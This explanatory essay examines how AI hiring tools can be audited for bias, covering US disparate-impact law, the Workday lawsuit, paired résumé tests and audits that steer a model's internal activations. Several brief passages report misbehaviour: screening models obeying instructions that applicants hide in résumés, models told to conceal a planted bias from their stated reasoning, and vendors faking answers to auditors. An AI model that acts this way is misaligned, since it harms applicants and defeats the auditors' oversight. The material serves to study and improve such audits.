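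Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) raises another problem for audits that only count outcomes. New Haven discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters outperformed others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. An employer that sees a low ratio and lowers the cutoff for one group would run a similar risk. Removing a criterion because it is unrelated to the job looks safer, but the employer first has to identify that criterion.

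None of this shows that auditors need model internals. A paired test can also reveal whether a name or another signal of race changes a decision, and the Office of Legal Counsel still accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intent. The retreat weakens the case for relying on selection rates alone much more than it weakens the case for auditing without access to internals.

The opinion also has limited reach. Epstein Becker Green, another law firm, points out that it binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that applicants can still bring disparate-impact suits under Title VII. An employer that stopped monitoring its selection rates because of the opinion could still lose such a suit.

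The opinion has met strong opposition. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that it mischaracterizes how proof works in disparate impact cases, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The National Women's Law Center (2026) credits disparate impact doctrine with making employers evaluate their selection criteria more rigorously. If that is right, judging employers by their results has led them to examine what causes those results, without requiring them to disclose how they make decisions.

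States are moving in the opposite direction from Washington. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general declared that disparate-impact liability remains valid under state and federal law (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). Connecticut has gone further with a law, in force since October, that bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

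### Can courts get the internals later?

People who favor judging hiring tools by their results argue that routine audits should measure outcomes for every tool, and that courts can order a closer look at the few that seem to discriminate. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other before trial, a process called discovery, and can subpoena outside companies. Companies whose results show no sign of discrimination would not have to reveal how their tools work.

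Mobley v. Workday is the most prominent test of this idea so far. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruiting software, in February 2023. He alleges that its AI features discriminate by race, age and disability, and says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening, according to PPC Land. The EEOC's *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024) supported him. The brief relied partly on EEOC guidance about adverse impact from hiring software, and the agency has since deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

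In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a group, so that other applicants could learn of the case and join. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the standard at that stage as low. More than 15,000 people have since joined. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law continue, because Workday has its headquarters there. The federal retreat doesn't directly threaten the age claim, since the Office of Legal Counsel left age discrimination law out of its opinion.

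On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the decisions at issue, and that two different companies built the three challenged features, which each customer switches on and configures. Workday also says there is no evidence that the features scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminates.

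After almost four years, the known disclosures are modest. *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) shows that Workday handed over a customer list in October 2025, along with volumes of other documents. In January 2026 the plaintiffs said they were still waiting for "bias audit documents, data and analysis". By November they had data for an expert to study, but Workday says the data didn't include applicants' ages, so the expert didn't analyze age. Workday also says the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the outcomes.

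Judge Lin blamed the plaintiffs' lawyers for much of the delay. They had not subpoenaed any of Workday's customers, and they seemed not to have downloaded some of the documents for months. They had also asked the court to compel Workday to produce customer data and bias testing, then never filed the further arguments the magistrate judge requested. So the slow progress is poor evidence that discovery can't work, though it does show how much discovery depends on the energy and money of private lawyers.

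Neither the January order nor Bot Mutiny's account of the November filings mentions source code, weights or activations. Mobley is therefore not yet an example of a court either obtaining a hiring model's internals or refusing to. The plaintiffs most obviously lack basic information about how old the applicants were, whom the software scored, and what each employer did with the scores. At this point, better records of results would probably help them more than a copy of the model.

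Discovery would be harder if the tool were built on a general-purpose model. The plaintiffs would have to subpoena the provider, which may not be a party to the case and could ask the judge to block or narrow a demand for its trade secrets. The plaintiffs could also obtain only what someone has kept, and the version that scored them may be gone before a judge rules on the request.

The plaintiffs in Kistler v. Eightfold AI, filed in California in January 2026, seek disclosure by a different route, using consumer reporting law rather than alleging discrimination directly. They argue that the law should apply because Eightfold gathers data about applicants and scores them as a credit bureau does. Mills expects a win to add transparency and correction rights for applicants. Those rights could help someone find a mistake in the data behind a score, but they would not necessarily reveal how the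 model turned the data into that score.

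## The case for better tests from outside the model

Auditors can learn a lot about how a model scores résumés from paired tests. If they ran these tests well, they might not need access to model internals. The remedy for audits that only count past decisions would then be better queries and enough documentation to choose them.

### Why outputs should be enough in principle

Think of a hiring tool as a function $f$ that takes an application and returns a decision. Pick an attribute, such as membership in a women's chess club, and let $x^+$ be an application that mentions it and $x^-$ the same application without it. The attribute affects somebody's decision only if

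$$f(x^+) \neq f(x^-)$$

for at least one application $x$. If no such application exists, nobody gains or loses from the attribute, whatever the model's activations look like, and it makes little sense to call it a decision factor. If one does exist, an auditor who submits that pair will see the decision change. So an auditor who could try every application would find every real factor without looking inside the model.

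The argument is sound if three conditions hold. The auditor has to see the same output as the recruiter, because the score can change without changing the label. Because many models choose their words partly at random, the same résumé can pass once and fail the next time, so the auditor has to compare how often each version passes. The model also has to handle test applications the same way as real ones, which it may not do if it can detect a test.

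Changing one detail in a résumé can also fail to reveal bias when another detail signals the same attribute. Suppose a résumé has a woman's name and the pronouns "she/her", and the model lowers the score if either is present. Swapping only the name won't change the score, because the pronouns still reveal her sex. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, dealt with this by replacing names, pronouns, titles and colleges together in 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They then asked the models to state each fictitious applicant's race and sex, and in most cases the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time.

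### What a finite search can establish

Auditors can't test every possible application. If résumés differed in only 40 yes-or-no attributes, there would be $2^{40}$ possible résumés, about 1.1 trillion. Auditors therefore have to use a sample, which limits what they can conclude when they find nothing. If an auditor changes one attribute in 1,000 real applications drawn at random and no decision changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the attribute changes fewer than about 0.3% of decisions, because $(1-0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$. In a tool that screens 100,000 people, the attribute could still change up to about 300 decisions, and these could all be in one occupation that the sample barely covered.

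Computer scientists have studied how to audit models with fewer queries. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) defined the basic problem, in which a regulator sends a company examples, gets decisions back, and tries to estimate the gap in selection rates with as few examples as possible. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) applies the idea to language models that return only a score, choosing queries to narrow the range of gaps consistent with the answers so far. But *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that even when the model's owner is honest, the minimum number of queries an auditor needs grows with the complexity of the patterns the model might follow.

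These methods make it easier to measure a gap between groups the auditor has already named. They don't help the auditor think of testing for something like membership in a women's chess club, which is the harder problem for outside testing.

### Telling a preference from noise

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, and the decision changes in 50 of them. In 40 of those, the man passes and the woman fails. In the other 10 it's the reverse. The gap in pass rates is

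$$\frac{40-10}{1000} = 3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

McNemar's test checks whether chance could produce this. It ignores the 950 pairs in which both versions got the same decision, because they provide no evidence of a preference either way. If the name made no difference, each of the other 50 would be like a coin toss, and about 25 would go each way. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}$, so the result is

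$$z = \frac{40-10}{\sqrt{40+10}} \approx 4.2$$

standard deviations from what chance predicts. Chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme about twice in 100,000 tries. (Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference to allow for small counts, which lowers $z$ to 4.1.)

The number of changed decisions matters as much as the gap. If 215 decisions had changed one way and 185 the other, the gap would still be 3 points, but $z$ would be only 1.5, which chance could easily produce. An erratic tool therefore makes real discrimination harder to detect.

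Some models are very sensitive to how a résumé is presented. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a test using résumés for 102 fictitious candidates. Chen and Xiao changed only the presentation, for example by polishing the prose or scrambling the layout as a bad file conversion might. They scored each résumé separately and then compared candidates for the same job. The changes altered who came out ahead, or whether two candidates tied, in 29% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model. These were small open models, and larger commercial ones may be steadier. Still, if a résumé fails after an auditor swaps the name, that single result is weak evidence that the name mattered, because the résumé might also have failed after a change to its bullet points.

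With enough pairs, an auditor can detect quite small preferences despite this noise. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs each, built around 6,006 real job postings, with names common among either white or Black Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, decided differently on the two names in 1,396 pairs, favoring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favored white names, and several favored Black names by a statistically significant margin of less than 1 point.

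OpenAI's models favored white names in 2023, favored Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no detectable gap in 2026. An audit of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, which may be released before New York's yearly audit is due.

### Letting a model propose the factors

Race and sex are obvious things to test. To find less obvious factors, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole search. They were looking for suppressed decision factors that a model leaves out of its stated reasoning. In their hiring test, a model read a résumé and a description of a software engineering job, explained its thinking, and decided whether to interview the applicant. The method works as follows:

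1. Software sorts the 1,336 applications into 10 clusters of similar texts and picks three from each cluster.
2. A language model reads those 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and lists attributes that might sway a biased reader. For each attribute, it writes one instruction for adding it to a résumé and another for removing it.
3. A second model follows these instructions to produce two versions of each application. A third model then rates a sample of the pairs, and the software discards the attribute if too many of the edits also changed something else that matters.
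4. The software checks the stated reasoning of the model under audit. It drops an attribute as openly acknowledged if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers, or in more than 30% of the answers where the decision changed. Merely mentioning the attribute doesn't count.
5. McNemar's test shows whether the changed decisions lean one way. Testing 90 harmless attributes at the usual 5% level would produce four or five false alarms, so the software divides 5% by the number of attributes. With 90 of them, a result must have a probability below about 0.0006 under pure chance. The 40-to-10 result above would pass easily.
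6. Testing starts with about 200 pairs per attribute and roughly doubles at each stage. The software accepts an attribute early only if the evidence is very strong, and gives up on one that has less than a 1% chance of ever reaching significance. This saves about a third of the cost.

The hiring test of GPT-4.1 started with 90 attributes. The software dropped 59 because the model cited them and 25 because the evidence was too weak. The remaining six were sex and race, each described in three ways.

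Across the seven models, the hiring gaps that survived were about 3 to 5 points. Five models favored women, and five favored applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. Researchers had already found both effects by hand in the same set of résumés. The new finding was that one model, QwQ-32B, invited applicants to interview 4 points more often if their résumés mentioned Spanish, though the job didn't require Spanish.

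That preference could be for people who speak several languages or for people who seem Hispanic. Arcuschin and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving four other models résumés that listed Spanish, French, German or Mandarin. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference. This suggests that ethnicity plays some part, but each comparison used only 200 pairs, and no effect was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

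The size of these gaps is also uncertain. When the researchers generated fresh edits three times for another model, Gemma 3 12B, the gap for Spanish was 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points. The direction stayed the same for all nine attributes they checked this way, so the method seems better at finding a preference than at measuring it. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may well have different preferences.

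An auditor would probably want to change step 4, which discards factors that a model cites. Some of these had much larger effects. For example, living near the job raised the interview rate by 20 points, and better English raised it by 21.5 points. Both factors could put some ethnic groups at a disadvantage, and an employer might struggle to justify using them for a particular job. A hiring audit should report such factors whether or not the model cites them.

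The method is cheap enough to repeat. Running all the tests on seven models and three kinds of decision cost about $5,000 in fees to model providers. For a tool with 1,000 applications and 100 candidate factors, Arcuschin and colleagues estimate $80 to $200 for preparation and $10 to $350 for each model. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that without automation, auditors must build dozens of matched résumés for each type of job and repeat the work whenever the model changes.

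### What the automated search misses

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method on biases they had planted. They told a model to approve or reject loan applications based on an attribute such as ethnicity, and to hide this from its written reasoning. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%). In another 40 cases, they told the model to state the bias openly, and the method correctly classified all of them as acknowledged.

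All six misses came from the check on stated reasoning. The paired tests detected a significant effect each time, but the software wrongly counted related words in ordinary financial reasoning as an admission. An auditor who only wanted to know what changed the decisions would have found all 40.

This result is weaker than it sounds, though. The instructions told the model to "always" approve or reject when the attribute was present, so the effects should have been easy to detect. More importantly, the planted attributes came from the list the method had already proposed. The experiment therefore tested whether the method can confirm a suspected factor, but not how many real factors the list misses.

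A factor can go untested because the model that lists the factors reads only 30 applications and might miss it. In hiring, the software also discarded 167 of 257 proposed attributes because the edits changed too much else. Age was discarded because the editing model made applicants look older by adding jobs from decades ago, which also gave them more experience. School prestige was discarded because swapping Harvard for a community college often changed the degree as well.

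Losing age as a tested attribute is a serious gap, as the age claim against Workday suggests. A person could probably write a cleaner test, for example by changing only the graduation dates, and the method accepts attributes that people suggest. But older applicants usually have longer careers, so a realistic résumé can't completely separate age from career length. Internal access might help here, because an auditor could try to change the model's estimate of age directly and leave the résumé alone. To do this, the auditor would use a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's activations that stands for a concept.

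McNemar's test can also miss a factor that changes many decisions. If 20 applicants lose interviews because they list a women's chess club and 20 others get interviews for the same reason, the two counts are equal and $z$ is zero. Auditors would have to test each type of job separately, as they should when they calculate impact ratios.

The wording of the job posting may also matter, and most audits hold it fixed. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to rate how well jobs suited candidates who differed only in a stated sex or race. Postings with words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, and words like "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed the drop. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who weren't white. The profiles stated sex and race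 outright, and the job titles in the main gender test changed along with the wording, so the effects in real screening could be smaller. Still, an auditor who tested only one posting could miss them.

### Auditing one decision at a time

The tests so far measure averages, but a rejected applicant will want to know whether an attribute changed their own result. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposes a paired test of each decision. The auditor takes an application, replaces the protected attributes and their close proxies with those of the advantaged group, changes nothing else, and scores it again. If the new score falls on the other side of the cutoff, those attributes changed the decision.

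In one of Barach's examples, an applicant was rejected with a score of 28.1, but the swap raised the score to 66.3, enough to advance. Barach also breaks such differences down by attribute, but here the amounts listed for sex, age and race add up to only about 21.5 of the 38 points, probably because they come from a simplified model of the scorer. The swap is good evidence that these attributes together affected the score, but the breakdown is a rougher guide to how much each contributed.

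This test requires the vendor to let the auditor query the tool and to disclose the cutoff. The auditor also needs a list of the attributes and proxies to replace, which is hard to draw up without knowing what information the tool receives. Testing each decision takes only two queries, and none of this requires access to model internals.

An auditor who knows the cutoff can list exactly the people who would have advanced if not for their protected attributes. In Barach's main test, these were 0.9% of the people. Without the cutoff, an auditor can only start with the largest changes in score. The 5% of decisions with the largest changes included 55% of the people harmed, but finding 80% of them required reviewing 34% of all decisions.

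Barach's main test used census records and a simple statistical model that Barach had trained to predict income. It treated a high predicted income as a decision to "advance" the person. Barach did not test a real hiring tool. The census records listed sex, race and age as separate entries in a table, so replacing them was easy. A language model reads a whole résumé, so an auditor would face the same editing problems that led Arcuschin and colleagues to discard most of their attributes.

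Noise is also a bigger problem for a single decision, because there are no other pairs to average over. An auditor could score each version of the application many times, and also score several rewordings that don't change the protected attributes. If swapping the name moves the score by 15 points and harmless rewording moves it by 2, the name probably mattered. If rewording moves it by 12, the auditor can't conclude much. Like any rerun, this requires access to the original version of the model.

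Even so, this kind of test could help the people who review rejections under Colorado's law, since they need to understand the principal factors behind a tool's output. A reviewer who could change the résumé and rerun the tool would learn more about those factors than one who only read the model's explanation.

Tests from outside the model will still miss proxies that nobody lists. When Barach reversed every decision that the protected attributes had changed, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Much of the remaining gap came through education and working hours, which Barach had treated as legitimate qualifications. Whether they are legitimate depends on the job and cannot be determined by querying the model.

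### What documentation would add

Documentation would help with all these tests, first by ensuring that the auditor tests the right thing. The vendor's prompt, screening rules and code can all change the results. Roy and colleagues found, for example, that when a model compared two résumés, their order affected which one it chose. An auditor who has the underlying model score applicants may therefore learn little about a tool that uses it to compare them.

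Even the formatting of a prompt can affect a model's scores. In Chen and Xiao's tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave the stronger candidate the higher score 62% of the time with a plain prompt and 78% with the chat format designed for the model. Other changes seem to matter less. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt for GPT-3.5 in four ways, and the race and sex gaps changed only slightly. But an auditor can't know in advance which changes are harmless, so the simplest solution is to test the tool exactly as the employer uses it.

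The vendor's code can also explain a reassuring result. If the code deletes names before the model sees a résumé, a test that swaps names will find no gap, and an auditor who doesn't know about the deletion could easily mistake this for evidence that the tool ignores race. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the Texas applications, the impact ratios barely changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text. An auditor who had read the code would know to skip the names and test things like hobbies, former employers and ways of writing.

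Documentation is probably most valuable for suggesting what to test, because the main weakness of outside testing is that someone has to think of each factor. An auditor might design one set of tests after reading a prompt that asks for "culture fit" and another after reading a developer's internal report of a problem with employment gaps. The auditor could add these to an automated search like that of Arcuschin and colleagues, so that the search no longer depends only on what a language model can guess from 30 applications.

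Documentation can also reveal weaknesses unrelated to an applicant's background. Some applicants hide instructions to AI screeners in their résumés. In Roy and colleagues' tests, the models followed such instructions up to about 96% of the time, but less than 6% of the time when the system clearly separated résumé text from its own instructions and rules. An auditor with the vendor's prompt and code could check for this protection and then test whether it works.

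The vendor's files won't cover everything, however. If a preference comes from the training of the general-purpose model, as QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers probably does, an auditor will find no sign of it in the vendor's prompt or code. There might be signs in the provider's training data, but those are far too large for anyone to read, so the auditor would need some idea of what to search for.

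## The case for giving auditors the model's internals

A preference that a model picked up in training doesn't appear in the vendor's prompt, but it must be somewhere in the weights, because the weights determine every answer. People who want auditors to see inside hiring models start from this fact. They accept that paired tests are useful, but object that an auditor who can only submit applications has to guess which ones to submit and learns little about why a decision changed.

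### The original argument

Casper and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. Their paper is about AI audits in general and cites New York City's hiring audit requirement only as one example of a rule that relies on them. They were also pushing back against companies such as Google, which lobbied the EU over its draft AI Act in 2021. Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

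Much of the case for giving auditors a model's internals concerns attacks. With gradients, a tester can find the change to an input that would push a model hardest toward a forbidden answer much faster than by trial and error. By retraining the model slightly, a tester can check whether dangerous knowledge that the developer tried to remove comes back. These are good reasons to give auditors the internals of a chatbot that might help someone commit a crime, but they have little to do with hiring bias, since most applicants aren't attacking the model and a preference for men's résumés isn't a hidden ability.

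Some of their other reasons do apply to hiring audits. One is that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still be biased in its reasoning. This is a good objection to impact ratios but a weaker one to paired tests, which can catch a tool that marks women down even when the overall ratio is 1.00.

A better reason is that queries can reveal a fault but can't rule one out without extra assumptions. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If nobody could train a classifier to tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of harmless sample conversations.

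The hiring version would show that nothing in the activations distinguishes women's applications from men's. This will rarely be true. Even a simple statistical model could infer sex and race from Gaebler and colleagues' redacted applications, so a large language model surely can too. The auditor will usually find that the model represents an applicant's sex, and will then have to find out whether it uses that information.

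Access to a model's internals could also help explain its decisions and repair its faults. Casper and colleagues point out that models' accounts of their own decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning, and that methods for explaining a decision from outside often misidentify its causes. When an auditor finds a problem from outside, the main remedy is to train the model on the examples it got wrong, which may leave the underlying fault in place. Tracing the fault to particular components would allow a more targeted fix, which would help an employer that has an impact ratio of 0.75 but doesn't know what to change.

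Their case for documentation applies more directly to hiring. If the documentation shows that the people who rated a model's answers during training came from an unrepresentative group, an auditor knows which social biases to look for. The developer's own test results show which tests it skipped. If the developer says it has fixed a bias, the auditor can judge the fix better with the retraining data and the weights from before and after retraining.

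Casper and colleagues argue that deeper access allows more scrutiny, so audits meant to provide a high level of scrutiny should have it. People who quote the paper's title sometimes miss that condition. They also argue that every audit should disclose what access the auditor had. They call internal access and thorough documentation necessary but not sufficient for rigor, and concede that nobody yet knows how to analyze a large model thoroughly. They don't try to answer whether hiring tools deserve the highest level of scrutiny.

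### The position in 2026

Casper has since co-written two papers that build on this argument by defining levels of access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for outside auditors of the leading AI companies to have "deep, secure access" to model internals, training processes and staff, in proportion to an audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to give. They define four levels of assurance, and consider the top two infeasible for now. At the lower levels the auditor relies more on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

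One of their proposals is that an audit's findings should state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. This would help with hiring tools whatever access auditors get, since an audit could then lapse when the provider replaces the model.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing. They also argue for continued access to model versions that have been replaced, which an auditor would need to rerun an old rejection. They note that even limited internal information, such as the probability of each possible answer, reduces noise. If swapping a name lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.62 to 0.56, an auditor who can see those probabilities needs only one query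 for each name to detect the difference. With only "yes" or "no" answers, the auditor would have to run about 1,000 queries for each name to have a good chance of detecting it.

Both papers are about the most capable models and large-scale dangers, so a hiring regulator can't simply adopt their access levels. Charnock and colleagues suggest that queries with minimal information may be enough for a new model that poses little systemic risk. By that standard, auditors would need no access to the internals of many models that screen résumés.

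To measure how much access helps, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors. They varied the size of each auditor, the number of queries it could make and the number of the audited model's layers it could see. In the first task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between two groups' average results in 1,650 small classifiers. Seeing more layers reduced the typical error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while making the auditor larger reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries also usually helped more than more layers. This makes sense, because the gap is calculated from the outputs, which the auditor already has.

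The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input. In hiring, a vendor might do this by secretly returning a similar man's score when an auditor submits a woman's application. An auditor that saw only the decisions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its average performance rose by 0.08 when it could see the raw score behind each decision, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by another 0.05 with the first (the middle layer added almost nothing). Together, these gains bring the average to only about 0.69, though the best combinations did better.

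These classifiers had five inputs each, so the results are weak evidence about language models. Still, someone who wants a more accurate impact ratio should ask for more data. The case for requesting internals is much stronger when there is reason to suspect that the vendor is faking its answers.

### Changing an applicant's sex inside the model

The computer scientists Hannah Cyberey, Yangfeng Ji and David Evans (2026) have developed an audit that uses a model's internals to look for bias. It changes how the model represents the applicant while keeping the words of the application the same, whereas a paired test changes the words. The auditor starts by writing down a requirement, such as "the decision must not depend on sex".

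1. **Find the direction.** The auditor runs the model on many texts that suggest one sex or the other and records the activations at each layer. The steering vector is the direction along which the two kinds of text differ. Cyberey and colleagues sort the texts by how strongly the model itself associates each one with a sex, and use a separate set of texts to choose the best vector. Call the chosen direction $\hat v$, with length 1.
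2. **Measure the signal.** Let $h$ be the model's activations for an application at that layer, and let $\bar h_0$ be the average for texts that suggest neither sex. The strength of the application's gender signal is
$$\rho = (h-\bar h_0)\cdot \hat v,$$
where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results.
3. **Move to neutral.** Subtracting the signal gives $h_0 = h - \rho\,\hat v$, which has no gender signal in this direction.
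4. **Shift.** The auditor replaces the activations with
$$h' = h_0 + \lambda k\,\hat v$$
and lets the model finish its calculation. Here $\lambda$ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. The number $k$ sets the size of a step, based on how widely the signal varies across the texts from step 1.
5. **Fit a line.** The auditor plots the model's output against $\lambda$ for all the test applications and fits a straight line. Its slope, $S$, is the sensitivity score.
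6. **Compare with a tolerance.** The model meets the requirement if $|S| \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest slope the auditor will treat as negligible.

For an example small enough to check by hand, suppose a layer has just two activations. An applicant's are $h = (3, 2)$, the neutral average is $(1, 1)$, the gender direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $k = 2$. The applicant's gender signal is

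$$\rho = (3-1)(0.6) + (2-1)(0.8) = 2,$$

so the neutral point is $(3,2) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 0.4)$. Suppose the rest of the model turns the activations into a probability of advancing the applicant:

$$P = 0.50 + 0.10\,h_1 - 0.15\,h_2.$$

| Setting | Activations | Probability of advancing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masculine, $\lambda=-1$ | (0.6, −1.2) | 0.74 |
| Neutral, $\lambda=0$ | (1.8, 0.4) | 0.62 |
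| Feminine, $\lambda=1$ | (3, 2) | 0.50 |

The slope is −0.12, or −12 percentage points for each unit of $\lambda$. With a tolerance of 2 points, this model would fail. The auditor tries eleven settings because a real model's response to $\lambda$ isn't linear.

The example also shows that a slope and an ordinary gap measure different things. The slope here is 12 points, but the distance between the masculine and feminine ends is 24. Real applicants may not be that far apart. If their gender signals ranged only from −0.3 to 0.3 on the $\lambda$ scale, the gap between the most masculine and most feminine applicants would be about 7 points. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that the texts they use to set the scale may not resemble the cases in an audit. An auditor could check this by measuring the signal in real applications before shifting it.

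### What the four tests found

Cyberey and colleagues compared their method with ordinary output tests on four simulated decisions, none of which involved hiring. The models had to judge criminal defendants, rate the credit of 1,000 German loan applicants, admit students to universities, and answer medical exam questions about patients. All were open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and some had extra training in law, finance or medicine.

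For admissions and medicine, both methods found mostly small effects. This matters because a method that reported bias everywhere would be useless.

When the researchers changed the applicant's stated sex in the credit test, Llama 3.1's average probability of predicting bad credit changed by 0.7 points, but the internal slope was much larger, at 5.1 points. On both measures, the model predicted bad credit more often for men, so an auditor looking only for bias against women would have missed it.

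The models' decisions and internals disagreed most in a simulated courtroom task. The models read only a statement by the defendant, in either African American or mainstream white English, and decided whether to convict. The researchers used 500 pairs of sentences and asked about each case five times. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, conviction rates differed by only 2.5 to 3 points between the two dialects, while the internal slope was about 20 points toward convicting Black defendants.

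### When the two kinds of test point in opposite directions

Cyberey and colleagues repeated the conviction tests with two changes to see how stable these results were. In the output test, they stated the defendant's race outright instead of suggesting it through dialect. In the internal test, they used a second steering vector, built from texts people wrote as themselves or from the perspective of another race. In this table, a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants, measured in points.

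| Model | Output test: dialect | Output test: race stated | Internal test: dialect vector | Internal test: identity vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

When the prompt stated race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than white ones. All the internal tests indicated bias in the opposite direction. An auditor's choice of method would therefore determine which group they told the public was being harmed.

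Cyberey and colleagues see this as a weakness of output tests. Their two output tests differed by up to 18 points, while the two vectors always agreed on the direction. They suggest that a change in wording may not match how a model represents race, and found that the models often associated a sentence with a different group from the one it was labeled with.

This defense is reasonable, but it doesn't fully resolve the problem. If the word "Black" strengthens the race signal and also lowers the conviction rate, it must affect the verdict by some other route too. Plausibly, developers have trained models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. The steering vector would then capture only part of how the model responds to race. Something similar may happen in hiring, where Gao and colleagues found that several recent models slightly favored Black names.

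Agreement between the two vectors is also weaker evidence than it seems. Except in Saul-7B, each model's two vectors point in fairly similar directions, so they should give similar slopes whether they represent race or something that often accompanies it in the texts, such as informal writing. The second vector eases this worry, since it didn't come from pairs of dialects. In the admissions task, though, the two race vectors gave Llama slopes with opposite signs (−0.15 and 0.25), although both are close to zero.

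Saul-7B's result is the least stable. The second vector cut its slope from 19.7 to 4.6. Cyberey and colleagues think this is probably because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales. They may well be right, but then a technical choice by the auditor changed the slope by a factor of about four. The safest reading is that Saul-7B leans toward convicting Black defendants when the race signal rises, but the size of the effect is unknown.

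### Did the internal test find real bias?

Cyberey and colleagues then tested whether their slopes reflected a bias that could affect someone. They went back to the German loan applications, removed any mention of sex, and inserted first names. They used US baby-name records to sort the names by the share of babies given each name who were girls. If a model is sensitive to gender, strongly masculine and feminine names should produce a larger gap than ambiguous ones.

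They did. In the next table, a negative number means that the model predicts bad credit less often for women.

| Model | Sex stated | Only the most gendered names | Internal test: first vector | Internal test: second vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 | −2.2 |

Llama's gap of 4.3 points with names is much closer to the internal results than to the 0.7 points from stating the applicant's sex. Fin-Llama3, a finance model, had seemed to treat women slightly worse when the prompt stated their sex. With names the direction reversed and matched the internal test. (Qwen's results were all between about 1 and 2 points in the same direction, so they don't help to decide between the methods.)

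This is the strongest evidence in the paper. The internal test pointed to an effect that the first output test had missed, and a better output test then confirmed it. An output test could therefore find the effect, but the internals gave the auditor a reason to keep looking after a reassuring result.

The confirmation is also fragile. Llama's gap fell from 4.3 points to 1.3 when the researchers added names that belong to one sex about 90% of the time. Those names still clearly signal sex, so it's odd that adding them shrank the gap so much. Names used almost exclusively by one sex may differ in other ways too, such as which ethnic groups use them. A hiring auditor should also care about the gap across the names that applicants actually have. When the researchers left out only the most ambiguous names, Llama's gap was about 0.5 points.

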